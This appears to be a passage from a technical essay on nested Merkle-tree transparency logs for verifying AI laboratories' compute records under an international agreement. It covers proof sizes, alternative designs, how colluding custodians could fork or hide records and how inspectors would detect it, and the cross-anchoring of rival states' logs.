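In the small example, X1's log has the four entries E1 to E4. State X's national log has one round of checkpoints, K1 to K4, from its four laboratories. The root log has one checkpoint from each state, MX, MY and MZ. An inspector from state Y holds the root checkpoint and wants proof of E3, which records the end of a training run. X1 sends E3, its own checkpoint K1, the national checkpoint MX, and six hashes.

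```
X1's log             sent: L4, P
  R4 = H(1 | P | H(1 | H(0 | E3) | L4))
  compare R4 with the root hash in K1

State X's log        sent: k2 = H(0 | K2),  s = hash over K3 and K4
  RX = H(1 | H(1 | H(0 | K1) | k2) | s)
  compare RX with the root hash in MX

Root log             sent: mY = H(0 | MY),  mZ = H(0 | MZ)
  RR = H(1 | H(1 | H(0 | MX) | mY) | mZ)
  compare RR with the root hash in the root checkpoint
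```

The inspector also verifies the signatures on K1, MX and the root checkpoint, including the witnesses' signatures on the root checkpoint. All three comparisons are necessary. If the inspector did not check R4 against K1, for example, X1 could prove that E3 was in some private list and then attach a genuine but unrelated checkpoint.

After a year of the running example, with a laboratory that makes a billion records, the proof is at most this large:

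| Part of the proof | Entries in the log | Hashes | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory log | 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 960 |
| National log | 210,240 | 18 | 576 |
| Root log | 157,680 | 18 | 576 |
| Three signed checkpoints | | | 336 |
| Total | | 66 | 2,448 |

Each checkpoint is 112 bytes, with 32 for the root hash, 8 for the log size, 8 for the time and 64 for the signature. Each witness signature adds another 64 bytes. If the laboratory also logged its data-centre traffic, at 42 trillion entries a year, its part of the proof would grow from 30 hashes to 46 and the whole proof to 2,960 bytes. Meiklejohn and colleagues built a registry whose proofs also have three parts. They measured a proof size of 2.2 kilobytes for about a billion entries. A laptop checked a proof in 46 microseconds.

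Once the root log contains the agency's 09:20 checkpoint, X1 can permanently store the laboratory and national parts of the proof with the record. Only the root log's part needs refreshing, because the inspector will hold a more recent root checkpoint. If X1 makes its billion records at an even rate, its log has about 168 million entries at 09:10 on 3 March, so its part of the proof takes 28 hashes. The national log has 35,356 entries, so its part takes 16. At the end of the year, the proof for this record therefore has 62 hashes instead of 66.

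All the records that a checkpoint covers for the first time, about 19,000 every ten minutes, also share the same upper parts. X1 needs to store only one receipt per checkpoint, or 52,560 a year, and can compute the laboratory part when an inspector asks for a particular record.

An inspector may want every record from March, not just one. Mih points out that the same kind of tree can prove that a run of consecutive entries is complete. X1 hands over all the entries between two positions, along with a few dozen hashes that cover the entries on either side. If X1 has dropped an entry from the middle, the root hash will not match.

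### Three ways to build the upper levels

In the design described so far, both upper levels are ordinary logs whose entries are checkpoints. The agency keeps every checkpoint it accepts, which takes about 24 megabytes a year. This lets it rebuild any receipt and lets monitors replay everything a laboratory has submitted. Two other constructions store less data or arrange it differently.

#### A tree rebuilt every round

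The best-documented working system with a similar structure is a commercial time-stamping service run by Guardtime, an Estonian company. *Keyless Signatures' Infrastructure* (Buldas, Kroonmaa and Laanoja, 2013) describes it after five years of operation. A customer sends the hash of a document to a gateway, a server usually on the customer's premises. The gateway hashes all the requests of the current round into a tree and sends only the top value to an aggregation server above it. That server does the same with the values from its own gateways, and so on through four layers. Every second, a core cluster spread over several European jurisdictions combines the last values into one global value. The reply travels back down immediately, and each server adds the hashes from its own tree, so the customer receives a token that links the document to the global value.

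Nobody keeps the trees, and Buldas and colleagues explain that the top values of the lower trees survive only in the customers' tokens. The core cluster keeps the global value for each second and adds it to a separate, permanent tree called the hash calendar. The company periodically publishes the calendar's top value in widely read media, and the customer can later extend the token so that it leads to a published value. Anyone can then verify the token without trusting that a signing key has stayed secret, which is why the company calls the signatures keyless. This is attractive for an arms agreement whose records might matter in thirty years.

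The tree has a fixed depth of 50 steps, enough in theory for about 10<sup>15</sup> signatures a second. Each customer and server has a reserved place in it, so a token also proves which server handled the request.

With ten-minute rounds, the hierarchy in the running example would need 2 hashes for the four laboratories of a state, 2 for the three states and 16 for a calendar of 52,560 rounds. Adding X1's own 30 hashes brings the total to 50, or 1,600 bytes.

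The saving has a drawback that matters little to Guardtime's customers and a great deal to inspectors, which is that nobody else can rebuild the path if the holder loses the token. A customer who time-stamps a contract will look after the token to prove the date later, but a laboratory under suspicion may prefer to lose it. The servers also hash each request without comparing it to the previous one. That is fine for unrelated documents, but X1's checkpoints are related, and X1 could get valid tokens for two that contradict each other. The agency could address both problems by running its five checks before hashing and keeping copies of the checkpoints and trees, but it would then be storing as much as an ordinary log does, to save 16 hashes per proof. The published calendar is the part worth borrowing, since the international body could publish its root hash in the same way.

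#### A map with one slot per laboratory

Meiklejohn and colleagues use a different arrangement for Mog, a registry designed for data such as the encryption keys of a messaging service's users. Mog keeps the data in a map, a hash tree in which each name has its own place, so a reader can look up a name directly. Whenever a value changes, the tree gets a new root hash, which the operator appends to an ordinary log called the map root log. Readers follow the checkpoints of that log.

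At the national level, the map would have four slots, each holding one laboratory's latest checkpoint. Proving X1's checkpoint for 09:10 would take 2 hashes within the map and up to 16 in a year's map root log, for a total of up to 18, the same as in the log of checkpoints. If the international body also kept a map, with one slot per state, the whole proof would again have 66 hashes.

The map holds only one checkpoint from X1 at a time. A verifier can also use it to prove that a laboratory has no checkpoint. In the large maps that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe, every possible name has a slot, and unused slots hold a standard empty value that can be proved like any other. If a data centre falsely claimed to be taking part, a verifier could prove that its slot was empty. With an ordinary log, someone would have to read every entry to establish that an arbitrary name was absent.

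The map's weakness is that its slots can change in any way between versions. The map root log proves that nobody has removed an old root, but not that X1's slot went from one honest checkpoint to its successor, so somebody has to check the slot in every version. In Mog, a user who had been away for a year had to download a 9.7-gigabyte proof when the operator made a new version every second, but only 5.5 megabytes when it made one every hour. With four slots and a new version every ten minutes, a year's check of X1 needs about 9 megabytes, for 52,560 checkpoints with two hashes each.

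| | Log of checkpoints | Tree rebuilt each round | Map with logged roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the custodian keeps | Every checkpoint | The top value of each round | Every map root, and the old slots if it is to rebuild receipts |
| Largest combined proof after a year | 66 hashes | 50 hashes | 66 hashes |
| How a reader finds X1's checkpoint for a given time | By position, if the order is fixed | Only from X1's token | By name |
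| If X1 loses its receipt | The custodians can rebuild it | Nobody can | The custodians can, if they kept the old slots |

With four laboratories per state, a log that lists checkpoints in the fixed order has most of the map's advantages and is simpler for foreign monitors to read. The map would be better if a state had to register a thousand data centres that constantly opened and closed, because each centre would keep its slot in the map while its position in the log kept shifting.

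### What the standards drafts cover

Mih's draft covers only one level of logs. It has rules for a company's log and for the outsiders who check its checkpoints, but none for an outsider who runs a log and passes on its own checkpoints. But entries can be any string of bytes, so state X's agency could use the same format for a national log whose entries are the laboratories' checkpoints.

Two of Mih's other rules would suit an agreement. A company that calls its log witnessed must name the witnesses, and a witness it runs itself does not count. The company may not claim any protection for entries made since the last witnessed checkpoint. Mih also warns that a log service can accept a checkpoint as an ordinary document without comparing it with the previous one. The receipt then proves only that the checkpoint existed at a certain time. An inspector who received such a receipt from state X's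 agency would need to know that the agency had skipped the comparison. Even a sound log does not prove that X1 has no other log.

SCITT, the IETF group that works on logs for supply chains, once came closer to a design with several levels. A July 2023 draft by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2023) included a short section called "Federation", marked as still under discussion. It described several log services under organisations that do not trust one another. A signed statement would collect a receipt from each service in turn. Each service would verify the earlier receipts before registering the statement, and its own receipt would endorse some of them. A supplier might run one service and its customer another, and the customer's service could require extra reviews. In the hierarchy, the international body would check the national agency's receipt in the same way.

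By March 2024, the IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2024) no longer contained the section. An IETF reviewer also asked what supported a sentence promising a "loose federation" of services, and the finished standard, which Birkholz and colleagues published in June 2026, has "a collective baseline" instead. The standard lets an issuer register one statement with several services, but the receipts are independent, and a reader may verify only one of them. State Y could therefore follow the standard and verify only its own agency's receipt, unless the agreement required the full chain.

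The finished standard also hinders stacking receipts. A service may use receipts in a statement's unsigned header to decide whether to register the statement, but it must empty that header before recording the statement. The upper log would therefore not commit to the lower log's receipt. A hierarchy built on the standard should make the national checkpoint the content of the statement, so that the root log commits to it. It should also require consistency proofs, because the standard obliges services to support only inclusion proofs.

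Under the IETF draft on Merkle Tree Certificates, competing certificate authorities will sign for each other's logs. There is no upper log, and each certificate carries an inclusion proof from its authority's own log. The draft's treatment of large signatures is still useful for a hierarchy. With ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, the three signatures in the combined proof would take 7,260 bytes even without witness signatures, more than three times as much as all the hashes.

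The draft's solution uses landmarks, which are selected sizes of a log whose hashes browsers receive in advance. A certificate that leads to one of those hashes needs no signatures. The member states of an AI agreement could similarly store the root log's root hash once a day. A proof that led to a stored hash could leave out the root checkpoint and all the witnesses' signatures. If the upper logs also recorded a hash of each lower signature instead of the signature itself, the proof would shrink to about 2,270 bytes, smaller than the proof with today's signatures. Inspectors would then rely on the custodians to have checked the laboratory's and the agency's signatures, but could demand the originals in a dispute. A record less than a day old might still need the signed proof, since no stored hash would cover it yet.

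## Who must stay honest in a nested hierarchy

State Y's inspectors could hold a valid combined proof that laboratory X1 shut down for maintenance on 3 March, while state Z's inspectors held an equally valid proof that X1 began a training run at the same time. Each proof would link a record to a genuine root checkpoint. Whether X1 can give the two states conflicting proofs depends on the custodians above it, whose work has three parts that can fail separately.

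### Three duties of a custodian

Every custodian must keep a single history. Under C2SP's *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a log's custodian must never sign a checkpoint that is inconsistent with one it signed before.

The national agency and the international body must also check each checkpoint against the last one they accepted from the same log before admitting it. The laboratory has no such duty, because its entries are records of its own work.

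Custodians must also let others read the entries. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source log software, gives discoverability as the main purpose of a log, meaning that whoever is responsible for checking a claim can find it without a tip from the person who relied on it. A custodian who keeps a perfectly ordered log but denies others access to it defeats that purpose.

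Breaches of these duties leave different evidence. A custodian that forks its log has signed two contradictory checkpoints, and anyone who holds both can prove it. A custodian that skips the admission check leaves the conflict in its own signed log. A custodian that refuses to hand over entries leaves no such evidence. The Trillian documentation acknowledges that a reader cannot prove that a log failed to serve a proof, so settling such complaints requires judgement.

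### The eight combinations

Suppose X1's log has 1,000 entries at 09:00 on 3 March, and X1 then splits it into two branches. Entry 1,001 records a maintenance shutdown in branch A, which state Y receives, and the start of a training run in branch B, which state Z receives. Both states' inspectorates require the full combined proof and verify the signatures of X1, the agency and the international body.

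It is easiest to reason from the top. Assume that Y and Z hold checkpoints of one and the same root log. If the international body checked each national checkpoint before admitting it, all of state X's checkpoints in the root log belong to one national log, and both proofs run through it. If the agency checked X1's checkpoints too, they all belong to one history, in which entry 1,001 has only one content. X1's fork therefore fails under these conditions:

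```
X1 keeps a single history
OR
the agency checks X1's checkpoints before admitting them, AND
    the agency keeps a single history
    OR the international body checks the agency's checkpoints
       and keeps a single history
```

If X1 is dishonest, the agency's admission check is the only safeguard. The international body cannot make up for a missing check, because under the procedure described so far it never compares X1's checkpoints with each other.

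In the table below, an honest custodian performs all three duties, and dishonest custodians cooperate.

| Laboratory | Aggregator | Root | What happens | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Honest | No fork | None needed |
| Honest | Honest | Dishonest | X1 has one history, but the body can fork the root log or show old versions of it | Root checkpoints held by different states |
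| Honest | Dishonest | Honest | X1 has one history, but the agency can leave out or delay its checkpoints | X1's own copies, and gaps in the fixed order |
| Honest | Dishonest | Dishonest | X1 has one history, but states may see different selections from it | Root checkpoints held by different states |
| Dishonest | Honest | Honest | Fork blocked by the agency | The refused checkpoint, if the agency logs it |
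| Dishonest | Honest | Dishonest | Fork blocked by the agency | The refused checkpoint, if the agency logs it |
| Dishonest | Dishonest | Honest | Fork recorded but not blocked | Entries of the national log |
| Dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest | Fork invisible below any single root checkpoint | Root checkpoints held by different states |

When the laboratory is honest, the custodians above it can hide its records but cannot invent others, because they cannot sign for X1. This protection fails if someone steals the signing key. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes an attacker who uses a log's stolen keys to show false versions to chosen readers without the legitimate operator's knowledge. If an honest agency accepted a forged checkpoint, X1's next genuine one would fail the comparison, and X1 would learn that someone else was signing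 in its name.

An honest agency blocks the fork even when the international body is corrupt. The body can show Y and Z two different root logs, but Z's proof also needs a national checkpoint that covers branch B, and the agency has never signed one. This works only if inspectors verify the agency's signature, which they can't do from the compact proof format described earlier because it replaces the lower signatures with hashes. A corrupt international body could then enter an invented national checkpoint in the root log, and Z's inspectors would accept it until they asked for the original signature. An agreement that uses compact proofs should therefore have inspectors fetch the original signatures for any important record.

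### Both branches in one national log

If the agency colludes with X1 but the international body is honest, the agency cannot fork the national log, because the international body would refuse the second version. The agency can still achieve the same result by entering both of X1's branches in a single national log.

Because of the fixed order, X1's entries are four positions apart, and the agency alternates between the two branches:

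| Round | Entry in the national log | Checkpoint from X1 | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 35,349 | Shared history, 1,000 entries | Both states |
| 09:10 | 35,353 | Branch A, 1,002 entries | State Y |
| 09:20 | 35,357 | Branch B, 1,004 entries | State Z |
| 09:30 | 35,361 | Branch A, 1,006 entries | State Y |
| 09:40 | 35,365 | Branch B, 1,008 entries | State Z |

The international body makes its six checks each round and finds nothing wrong. The agency's signature is valid, exactly four entries have been added to the national log, and no earlier entry has been changed or removed. None of the checks compares entry 35,353 with entry 35,357, so the body doesn't discover that no consistency proof between them could exist.

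The two inspectorates' checks also pass. X1 can give state Y a valid consistency proof from entry 35,353 to entry 35,361, and state Z one from entry 35,357 to entry 35,365. If the inspectors then compare root checkpoints, as they should, the checkpoints will match.

X1's checkpoints are all anchored in the root log, but they are not consistent with each other. Anchoring shows that a checkpoint existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. Someone still has to test whether two checkpoints of the same log are consistent. *Catena*, Tomescu and Devadas's design for a log built on Bitcoin, makes a similar distinction. Its log gives every reader the same sequence of statements (historical consistency), but users have to check for themselves that the statements agree with each other (internal consistency). In the paper's example, auditors who jointly publish summaries of a database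 in such a log could not show different summaries to different people. They could publish summaries that contradict each other, but anyone who replayed the full data would notice.

Tomescu and Devadas add that internal checks are useless without a shared history. In their example, Alice and Bob each check a log of encryption keys and find their own key correct, but they are looking at different versions, each with a false key for the other person. An AI agreement needs both internal checks and a shared history, and the root log supplies only the shared history.

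Entering both branches in one log still has a serious disadvantage for the colluders. Once the root log covers the national checkpoint, the agency can never remove entry 35,353 or entry 35,357, and both carry X1's signature. Anyone who obtains the national entries years later, perhaps from a defector or a new government, will find the fraud. The risk of later discovery may deter a cautious state, but it doesn't help inspectors who need an answer this month.

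### Letting a monitor read the national entries

A monitor with access to the national log would compare entries 35,353 and 35,357, ask for the consistency proof between them, and never receive it. The agency should store each proof with its checkpoint. Otherwise X1 could later claim to have lost the data needed to produce one.

Monitoring the four laboratories of state X would take little work. A monitor would read 576 checkpoints a day. If each laboratory's log held a billion records, a consistency proof would contain at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes, and a day's checkpoints and proofs would total about 640 kilobytes.

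The monitor must also rebuild the national root hash from the entries it received and compare it with the national checkpoint in the root log. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, explains that the operator of a certificate log used by browsers may be able to tell a monitor, which downloads everything, from an ordinary reader, who asks for one proof. The operator could then hide an entry from the monitor while proving its inclusion to the reader. In the hierarchy, an honest international body holds the agency to one root hash per round, and an altered copy of the entries would not produce that hash.

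It is harder to make sure that the monitor acts on what it finds. Treitz analyses a dishonest monitor that discovers a false certificate and ignores it. Outsiders cannot distinguish this monitor from one that never received the certificate. Treitz sketches a remedy in which the monitor signs a receipt for what it has seen, so that if the false certificate is discovered later, the receipt shows that the monitor saw it and did not report it. The monitor of a national log could likewise sign a statement for every round it checked, which would make it accountable if entries 35,353 and 35,357 were later discovered.

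A custodian's own auditors are a weak substitute for third-party ones. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes a log-based directory of encryption keys. Users' devices check its consistency and exchange log hashes in a small share of their messages. Apple acknowledges that only third-party auditors can detect some of the remaining inconsistencies, but it planned to launch with an internal auditing service because its log was receiving more than two billion entries a week. A national log with 576 entries a day is small enough for third parties to audit. The obstacle there is secrecy, because the agency that admitted both branches also decides who may read them.

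### Having the international body check the laboratories

The agency could instead be required to send the international body the four new laboratory checkpoints in every round, with their consistency proofs. The body would keep its own record of the last checkpoint it accepted from each laboratory and repeat the agency's comparison. After accepting X1's checkpoint for 1,002 entries of branch A, it would receive X1's checkpoint for 1,004 entries of branch B and ask for a consistency proof, but would not receive one.

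The body also has to check that the four checkpoints it examined are the ones in the national log. It can do this efficiently with a technique from Meiklejohn and colleagues, which represents a stretch of a log by the smallest set of hashes that covers it. Before the 09:10 round the national log has 35,352 entries, which is 32,768 + 2,048 + 512 + 16 + 8, so five hashes cover all of it. The body keeps those five, hashes the four checkpoints it has just verified, and computes the new national root hash itself. If the agency had put a different checkpoint in the log, its signed root hash would not match the one the body computed.

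The body would receive 1,728 checkpoints a day from the twelve laboratories in the example, or about 1.9 megabytes with their proofs. At the speeds Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, verifying them would take about a third of a second of computing time.

With this change, one honest custodian at any of the three levels is enough to stop the fork. The body should refuse only the offending laboratory's entry and record the refusal in the root log. If it rejected the whole national checkpoint, X2, X3 and X4 would lose their receipts because of X1's fraud.

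The body would have to do some of the work that a national level was meant to do for it. It would need every laboratory's current public key, and it would learn how fast each laboratory's log was growing, which states may consider sensitive, but it would not see any records. This repair requires less of a suspected state than the other available ones, because the agency need not open its log to any foreign reader.

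### One slot per laboratory per round

The fixed order already gives X1 one numbered place in each round. If inspectors check an entry's position as well as its hash, the agency cannot prove two different checkpoints for X1 at 09:10. Other designs use the same idea. *ClaimChain* (2017), a scheme for distributing messaging users' encryption keys, prevents a chain's owner from putting two claims with the same label in one block and showing them to different readers. In *A Protocol for Compliant, Obliviously Managed Electronic Transfers* (2025), several payment ledgers can enter their root hashes in a shared ledger, which holds one root hash per ledger for each time step. Operators can stack such ledgers without limit.

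Slots alone do not stop the alternation between branches, since the agency uses a different slot each time. A proof must also link each slot to the one before it. *Catena* does this by turning each statement into a Bitcoin transaction that spends an output of the previous one. Bitcoin prevents anyone from spending the same output twice, so each statement can have only one valid successor. Earlier schemes that placed their summaries in Bitcoin lacked this link, so a reader had to download the entire record of transactions, almost 90 gigabytes in 2016, to be sure that no conflicting summary existed. With Tomescu and Devadas's link, a reader needed less than 35 megabytes, plus about 600 bytes for each statement.

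Consistency proofs do not rule out rival branches automatically as Bitcoin does, so an inspectorate has to check the link between each pair of consecutive slots. If state Y did this for X1 from 1 January to the 09:10 round on 3 March, it would check 8,839 slots and download about 14 megabytes. Checking a random selection would take less work but could miss a rival branch. If the agency entered branch B only once, to give state Z a single receipt, Y's selection would probably not include that slot.

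The states could agree that every inspectorate will always check X1's slot for the midnight round. All of them would then receive the same checkpoint, and each would request proof that it is consistent with every X1 checkpoint the inspectorate had relied on that day. If Y had relied on branch A and Z on branch B, X1 could give valid proofs to at most one of them. This would reveal a fork within a day, without anyone having to read the other 143 slots or any other laboratory's entries.

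The slots have to belong to registered laboratories, since a laboratory with two identities would have two slots. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (Alimoğlu, 2026) describes a system with a similar limit that records AI outputs on a blockchain. One recorder cannot enter two claims under the same identifier, but two recorders can enter conflicting claims under it. If X1 registered a subsidiary as a fifth laboratory, it could keep a second history there without forking any log. Only inspectors who know which buildings and chips belong to which log could prevent that.

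### When all three custodians collude

If the laboratory, the agency and the international body all cooperate, they can keep two complete hierarchies. State Y sees branch A under one version of the national log and one version of the root log, while state Z sees branch B under different versions of both. Every proof is valid in both hierarchies, and none of the repairs described so far helps, because they all assume that everyone sees the same root log.

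As with any fork, the colluders then have to keep the two groups apart indefinitely. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes fork-linearizability, which ensures that separated readers can never be rejoined unnoticed, as the strongest guarantee available when readers cannot communicate. The international body would have to assign every member state to one group and never make a mistake, because a single comparison of root checkpoints between the groups would expose the fork.

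Adding another log on top would only move the problem to that log. In notes from 2021, Sigsum developers considered logs whose entries are the checkpoints of other logs. One objected that the idea was recursive, because readers would still have to know that everyone saw the same log of checkpoints. The recursion stops only if outsiders witness the top log or compare their views of it.

Any two sets of signers on the root log must share an honest witness, and this determines how large the quorum must be. If F of the N witnesses may be dishonest, two sets of Q signers overlap in at least 2Q − N witnesses, so 2Q − N must exceed F.

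```
N = 3,   F = 1:   Q = 3    (the dishonest state can block every checkpoint)
N = 4,   F = 1:   Q = 3    (the other three can carry on without it)
N = 10,  F = 3:   Q = 7
```

An agreement among three states that used their own agencies as witnesses would need signatures from all three, so any one state could stop the root log by refusing to sign. With a fourth witness from a neutral country, the log could continue without the refusing state, provided the other three witnesses stayed online. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust"* uses the same rule, which requires more than three times as many witnesses as possible colluders, so more than 3,000 witnesses could withstand 1,000 colluders.

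Even with a sound quorum, a corrupt international body could skip its admission check and enter both versions of the national log in one root log. But every member state could then read the conflicting national checkpoints, with the agency's signature, in that root log.

If two states find that their root checkpoints conflict, they have evidence against the international body only. Treitz modelled this situation for certificate logs in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. When browsers shared only checkpoints with an honest monitor, the monitor could identify a log operator that had forked its log, but not whether the authority that issued a certificate was also at fault. A malicious operator could also raise the alarm over a valid certificate. When browsers sent the certificates themselves, with the log's signed promises to include them, the monitor could hold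 the issuing authorities accountable too, even if the log operators were dishonest. States Y and Z should therefore exchange their whole proofs, because the two national checkpoints would implicate the agency and the two laboratory checkpoints would implicate X1.

### Omitted records and stale checkpoints

A custodian can deceive inspectors by leaving out a record, without forking its log. If X1 runs a training job and never logs it, its single history will still pass every consistency check. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) makes the general point that a log can carry records, but someone has to supply the rules on which records must exist. Sequence numbers reveal a gap in a series of messages, but they cannot reveal that a system failed to produce another message when it should have.

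Signed promises can expose some omissions. The operator of a certificate log gives whoever submits a certificate a signed promise to include it, typically within 24 hours. If the certificate never appears, the promise and a failed inclusion proof show that the operator broke its commitment. Apple makes a similar commitment for its key directory, with a 48-hour limit, and users' devices check that Apple has met it. Monitors that have never seen the promise will miss the omission, because they cannot tell which entry is missing.

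In the hierarchy, promises would be most useful to an honest laboratory whose government wanted to frame it. The agency would sign a promise for each checkpoint it received. If the agency then entered a notice at position 35,357 that X1 had sent nothing, X1 could produce the promise. An outside supplier, such as a chip manufacturer, could also submit its delivery record to X1's log and keep X1's promise as evidence in case the record never appeared. When the only parties who know about an event are colluding, nobody holds a promise, and inspectors have to rely on chip counts, power meters and informants.

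Stale checkpoints are harder to punish, because everything the reader receives is genuine. In an attack that the Sigsum developers described, witnesses have signed checkpoints *a* to *f*, but whoever supplies one monitor passes on only *a*, *b* and *c*. The attacker then enters a damaging record under checkpoint *g*, which others accept while the monitor remains weeks behind. Neither the log nor the witnesses have misbehaved, so there is nothing to prove against them afterwards.

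The developers disagreed about the solution. One wanted monitors to seek out checkpoints from several sources. Another thought this too great a burden and wanted witnesses to verify the date on each checkpoint. But a witness that signs old checkpoints as though they were new is hard to catch. The notes compare this to two people who must sign a document on the day it is dated. If one of them forgets and signs two weeks later, no one can tell from the document that the signature was late. The notes therefore suggest labelling each witness key to show whether its signatures attest to consistency, freshness or both.

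A fixed timetable lets inspectors use one freshness check for all levels. A root checkpoint dated 12:00 should cover the national checkpoint of 11:50, which should cover X1's checkpoint of 11:40. If state Y has a current root checkpoint, the agency cannot pass off an older X1 checkpoint as the latest. Y should obtain root checkpoints from several member states as well as from the international body, because that body could delay Y by withholding new ones.

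### Compared with a flat log

Without upper levels, the states could witness each laboratory's log directly. X1's branch B would then fail if an honest witness whose signature it needed had already signed branch A, whatever the agency did. But each state would have to follow twelve logs in the example, and many more in a larger agreement.

The hierarchy replaces those twelve comparisons with one at the top. Two states that hold the same root checkpoint know that they share one list of national checkpoints. They can infer that X1 has a single history only if the admission checks below the root took place. If the agency skipped its check, the evidence is at positions 35,353 and 35,357 of a log held by the suspected state, and inspectors who follow only the root log cannot read it.

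Inspectorates can recover most of what a flat log would give them if, whenever they compare root checkpoints, they also exchange the laboratory checkpoints they have relied on. State Y would show X1's checkpoint for 1,006 entries, and state Z would show X1's checkpoint for 1,004. Without needing the agency's permission, they would ask X1 for a consistency proof, which it could not supply. Each state would send 1,344 bytes to cover all twelve laboratories.

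## Cross-anchoring: entering each party's checkpoints in rivals' logs

States X, Y and Z could do without an international root log if each entered the others' checkpoints in its own national log. Every ten minutes, state X's agency would send its latest checkpoint, a signed summary of its log, to the agencies of Y and Z and receive theirs in return. Both agencies would then hold copies of X's checkpoints in their logs, and neither has any wish to help X rewrite its records.

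Cross-anchoring is older than the browsers' certificate logs. Maniatis and Baker (2002), in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, described it for services that do not trust one another, such as two time-stamping companies with separate customers. In the paper's opening example, a financial regulator accuses an accountant of using obsolete figures, and the accountant must prove which documents her client gave her at the time. The client may have altered or erased its own records, so she needs a history that someone else also holds.

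### How two histories become entangled

Each service in this scheme keeps a chain of hashes. At every step it hashes together the step number, the previous hash and a digest of its current records. Maniatis and Baker call the result an authenticator. Like a root hash, it commits the service to everything before it. The services exchange authenticators only at selected steps, for instance every 600th.

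An exchange from state Y to state X goes as follows:

1. Y sends X a thread, which is a signed message containing Y's name, the step number and Y's authenticator for that step.
2. Y adds a precedence proof, the hashes that lead from the last authenticator X received from Y to the new one. X recomputes them and accepts the thread only if they arrive at the new authenticator.
3. X files the thread in its thread archive, a hash tree of everything the other services have sent it. X then hashes the archive's digest together with the digest of its own records, and the result goes into X's next authenticator.
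4. X sends back a receipt. This connects the last authenticator Y holds from X to the present, proves that Y's thread is in the newest version of the archive, and gives the hashes that turn that version into X's next authenticator.

If X was at step 1 when the thread arrived, its next authenticator, T2, is:

```
D  = H(digest of X's own records | digest of X's thread archive)
T2 = H(2 | T1 | D)
```

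From then on, X cannot remove Y's thread without changing T2 and every later authenticator. The receipt has to link the thread to T2, because X could otherwise file the thread in a spare copy of the archive that never became part of X's history.

Modern logs can do the same without a separate archive. Y's checkpoint serves as the thread, and a consistency proof serves as the precedence proof. X enters the checkpoint in its log like any other record, and the receipt is an inclusion proof against X's next checkpoint. A consistency proof for a billion entries takes less than one kilobyte, while a precedence proof in the 2002 design could reach 20 kilobytes for a history of a billion steps.

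### Dating a rival's records

Two exchanges, one in each direction, let Y place an event in X's history within an interval of its own. In the example that Maniatis and Baker use, with the names changed to X and Y, Y sends a thread at its step 1, and X sends one at its step 3:

```
State Y:   Y1 -------------------------> Y5 -----> Y7
             \                           ^
              v                         /
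State X:       X1 -----> X2 -----> X3 -
```

Y can bound when X2 happened using documents it already holds, without relying on X's clock or honesty. Its receipt from X shows that X computed X1 using Y1, so Y1 came first. The thread that X sent at X3 included a precedence proof running from X1 through X2. Y filed that thread before computing Y5, so X3 came before Y5. Since nobody can compute a hash before its inputs exist, X2 must fall after Y1 and no later than Y5. The documents would remain valid if X later left the agreement.

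The result is useful for audits. If Y chooses at Y7 which records to examine, it can show that X had already committed to everything in X2.

More frequent exchanges narrow the window. With an exchange every ten minutes, Y's checkpoint of 09:10 goes into X's checkpoint of 09:20, which goes into Y's checkpoint of 09:30. Y can then date anything X first committed to in its 09:20 checkpoint to a twenty-minute window. With one exchange a day, the window would be about a day.

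The window dates X's commitment to a record, but the event itself may be older. Laboratory X1 could start a training run at 08:00 and log it at 09:15. It could also have written the record weeks earlier and held it back. Inspectors can rule out the second possibility by requiring each record to quote Y's latest root hash, which nobody could have known in advance. Maniatis and Baker use the same method when they feed each authenticator into the service's next state. No hash can rule out late logging, but X cannot claim to have declared in January a run that it first logged in March.

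Maniatis and Baker describe their method as sound but incomplete. It never proves a false order of events, but it cannot prove every true one. A service that secretly keeps two histories can exploit this limitation.

### Hof's cross logging for certificate logs

Fifteen years later, *STH Cross Logging* (Hof, 2017) proposed a one-way version for the browsers' certificate logs, where a checkpoint is called an STH. A "bound" log submits its checkpoints to a "witnessing" log run by a different operator. The witnessing log records checkpoints from a log whose key it trusts, but the draft does not require it to compare each one with the last, as a witness would.

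Other parties, the auditor and the monitor, compare the checkpoints. An auditor (a verifier in the terms used so far) that has received a checkpoint from the bound log checks that it appears in the witnessing log and is consistent with another checkpoint the auditor knows. Hof warns that this does not show that the bound log submitted only consistent checkpoints, since the witnessing log might also contain one from a different version of the bound log. To find out, the monitor reads every entry of both logs and tests each of the bound log's checkpoints in the witnessing log against the bound log's entries.

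A log that forked could stop submitting checkpoints, so Hof requires submission at a fixed frequency and treats a missed deadline as misbehaviour by the bound log. The monitor must also check the age of the latest checkpoint, allowing for the combined delay of both logs in including new entries. Certificate logs typically have up to 24 hours to include an entry, so the combined delay could be two days.

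*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes a similar system for updates to Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Hof and Carle wanted an outside log because Debian would be checking itself if it ran the monitors, and an attacker who broke into one Debian log could probably break into a second. They kept the connection between logs as simple as possible, so each log has to support only one new type of entry. State Y's agency could likewise accept checkpoints from X without adopting X's other formats.

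The arrangement also protects the bound log from a hostile witnessing log. State Y cannot sign for X, and X holds Y's signed promise to include each checkpoint. Hof and Carle expect some protection even for users who don't check the other log, since a log's operator cannot tell which users do. This would help much less among three governments, because X knows which inspectorates rely on its records and may learn from experience which of them skip the check.

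Nothing came of the Internet-Draft, which Hof submitted as an individual and which expired in May 2018 after one version. Three months before it appeared, Ben Laurie of Google, a co-author of RFC 9162, had called cross-logging "the way to go" on the IETF's certificate transparency mailing list (Laurie, 2017). But Hof had built on version 2 of the certificate log standard, and even in 2026 Treitz knew of no implementation that had adopted that version. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), the working group's own proposal for browsers and websites to pass checkpoints around, was submitted to the IETF's steering group but also expired. A September 2023 message to the mailing list noted that the working group had closed. This history is only weak evidence against cross-anchoring, since even a sound extension to an unused standard would have gone unused.

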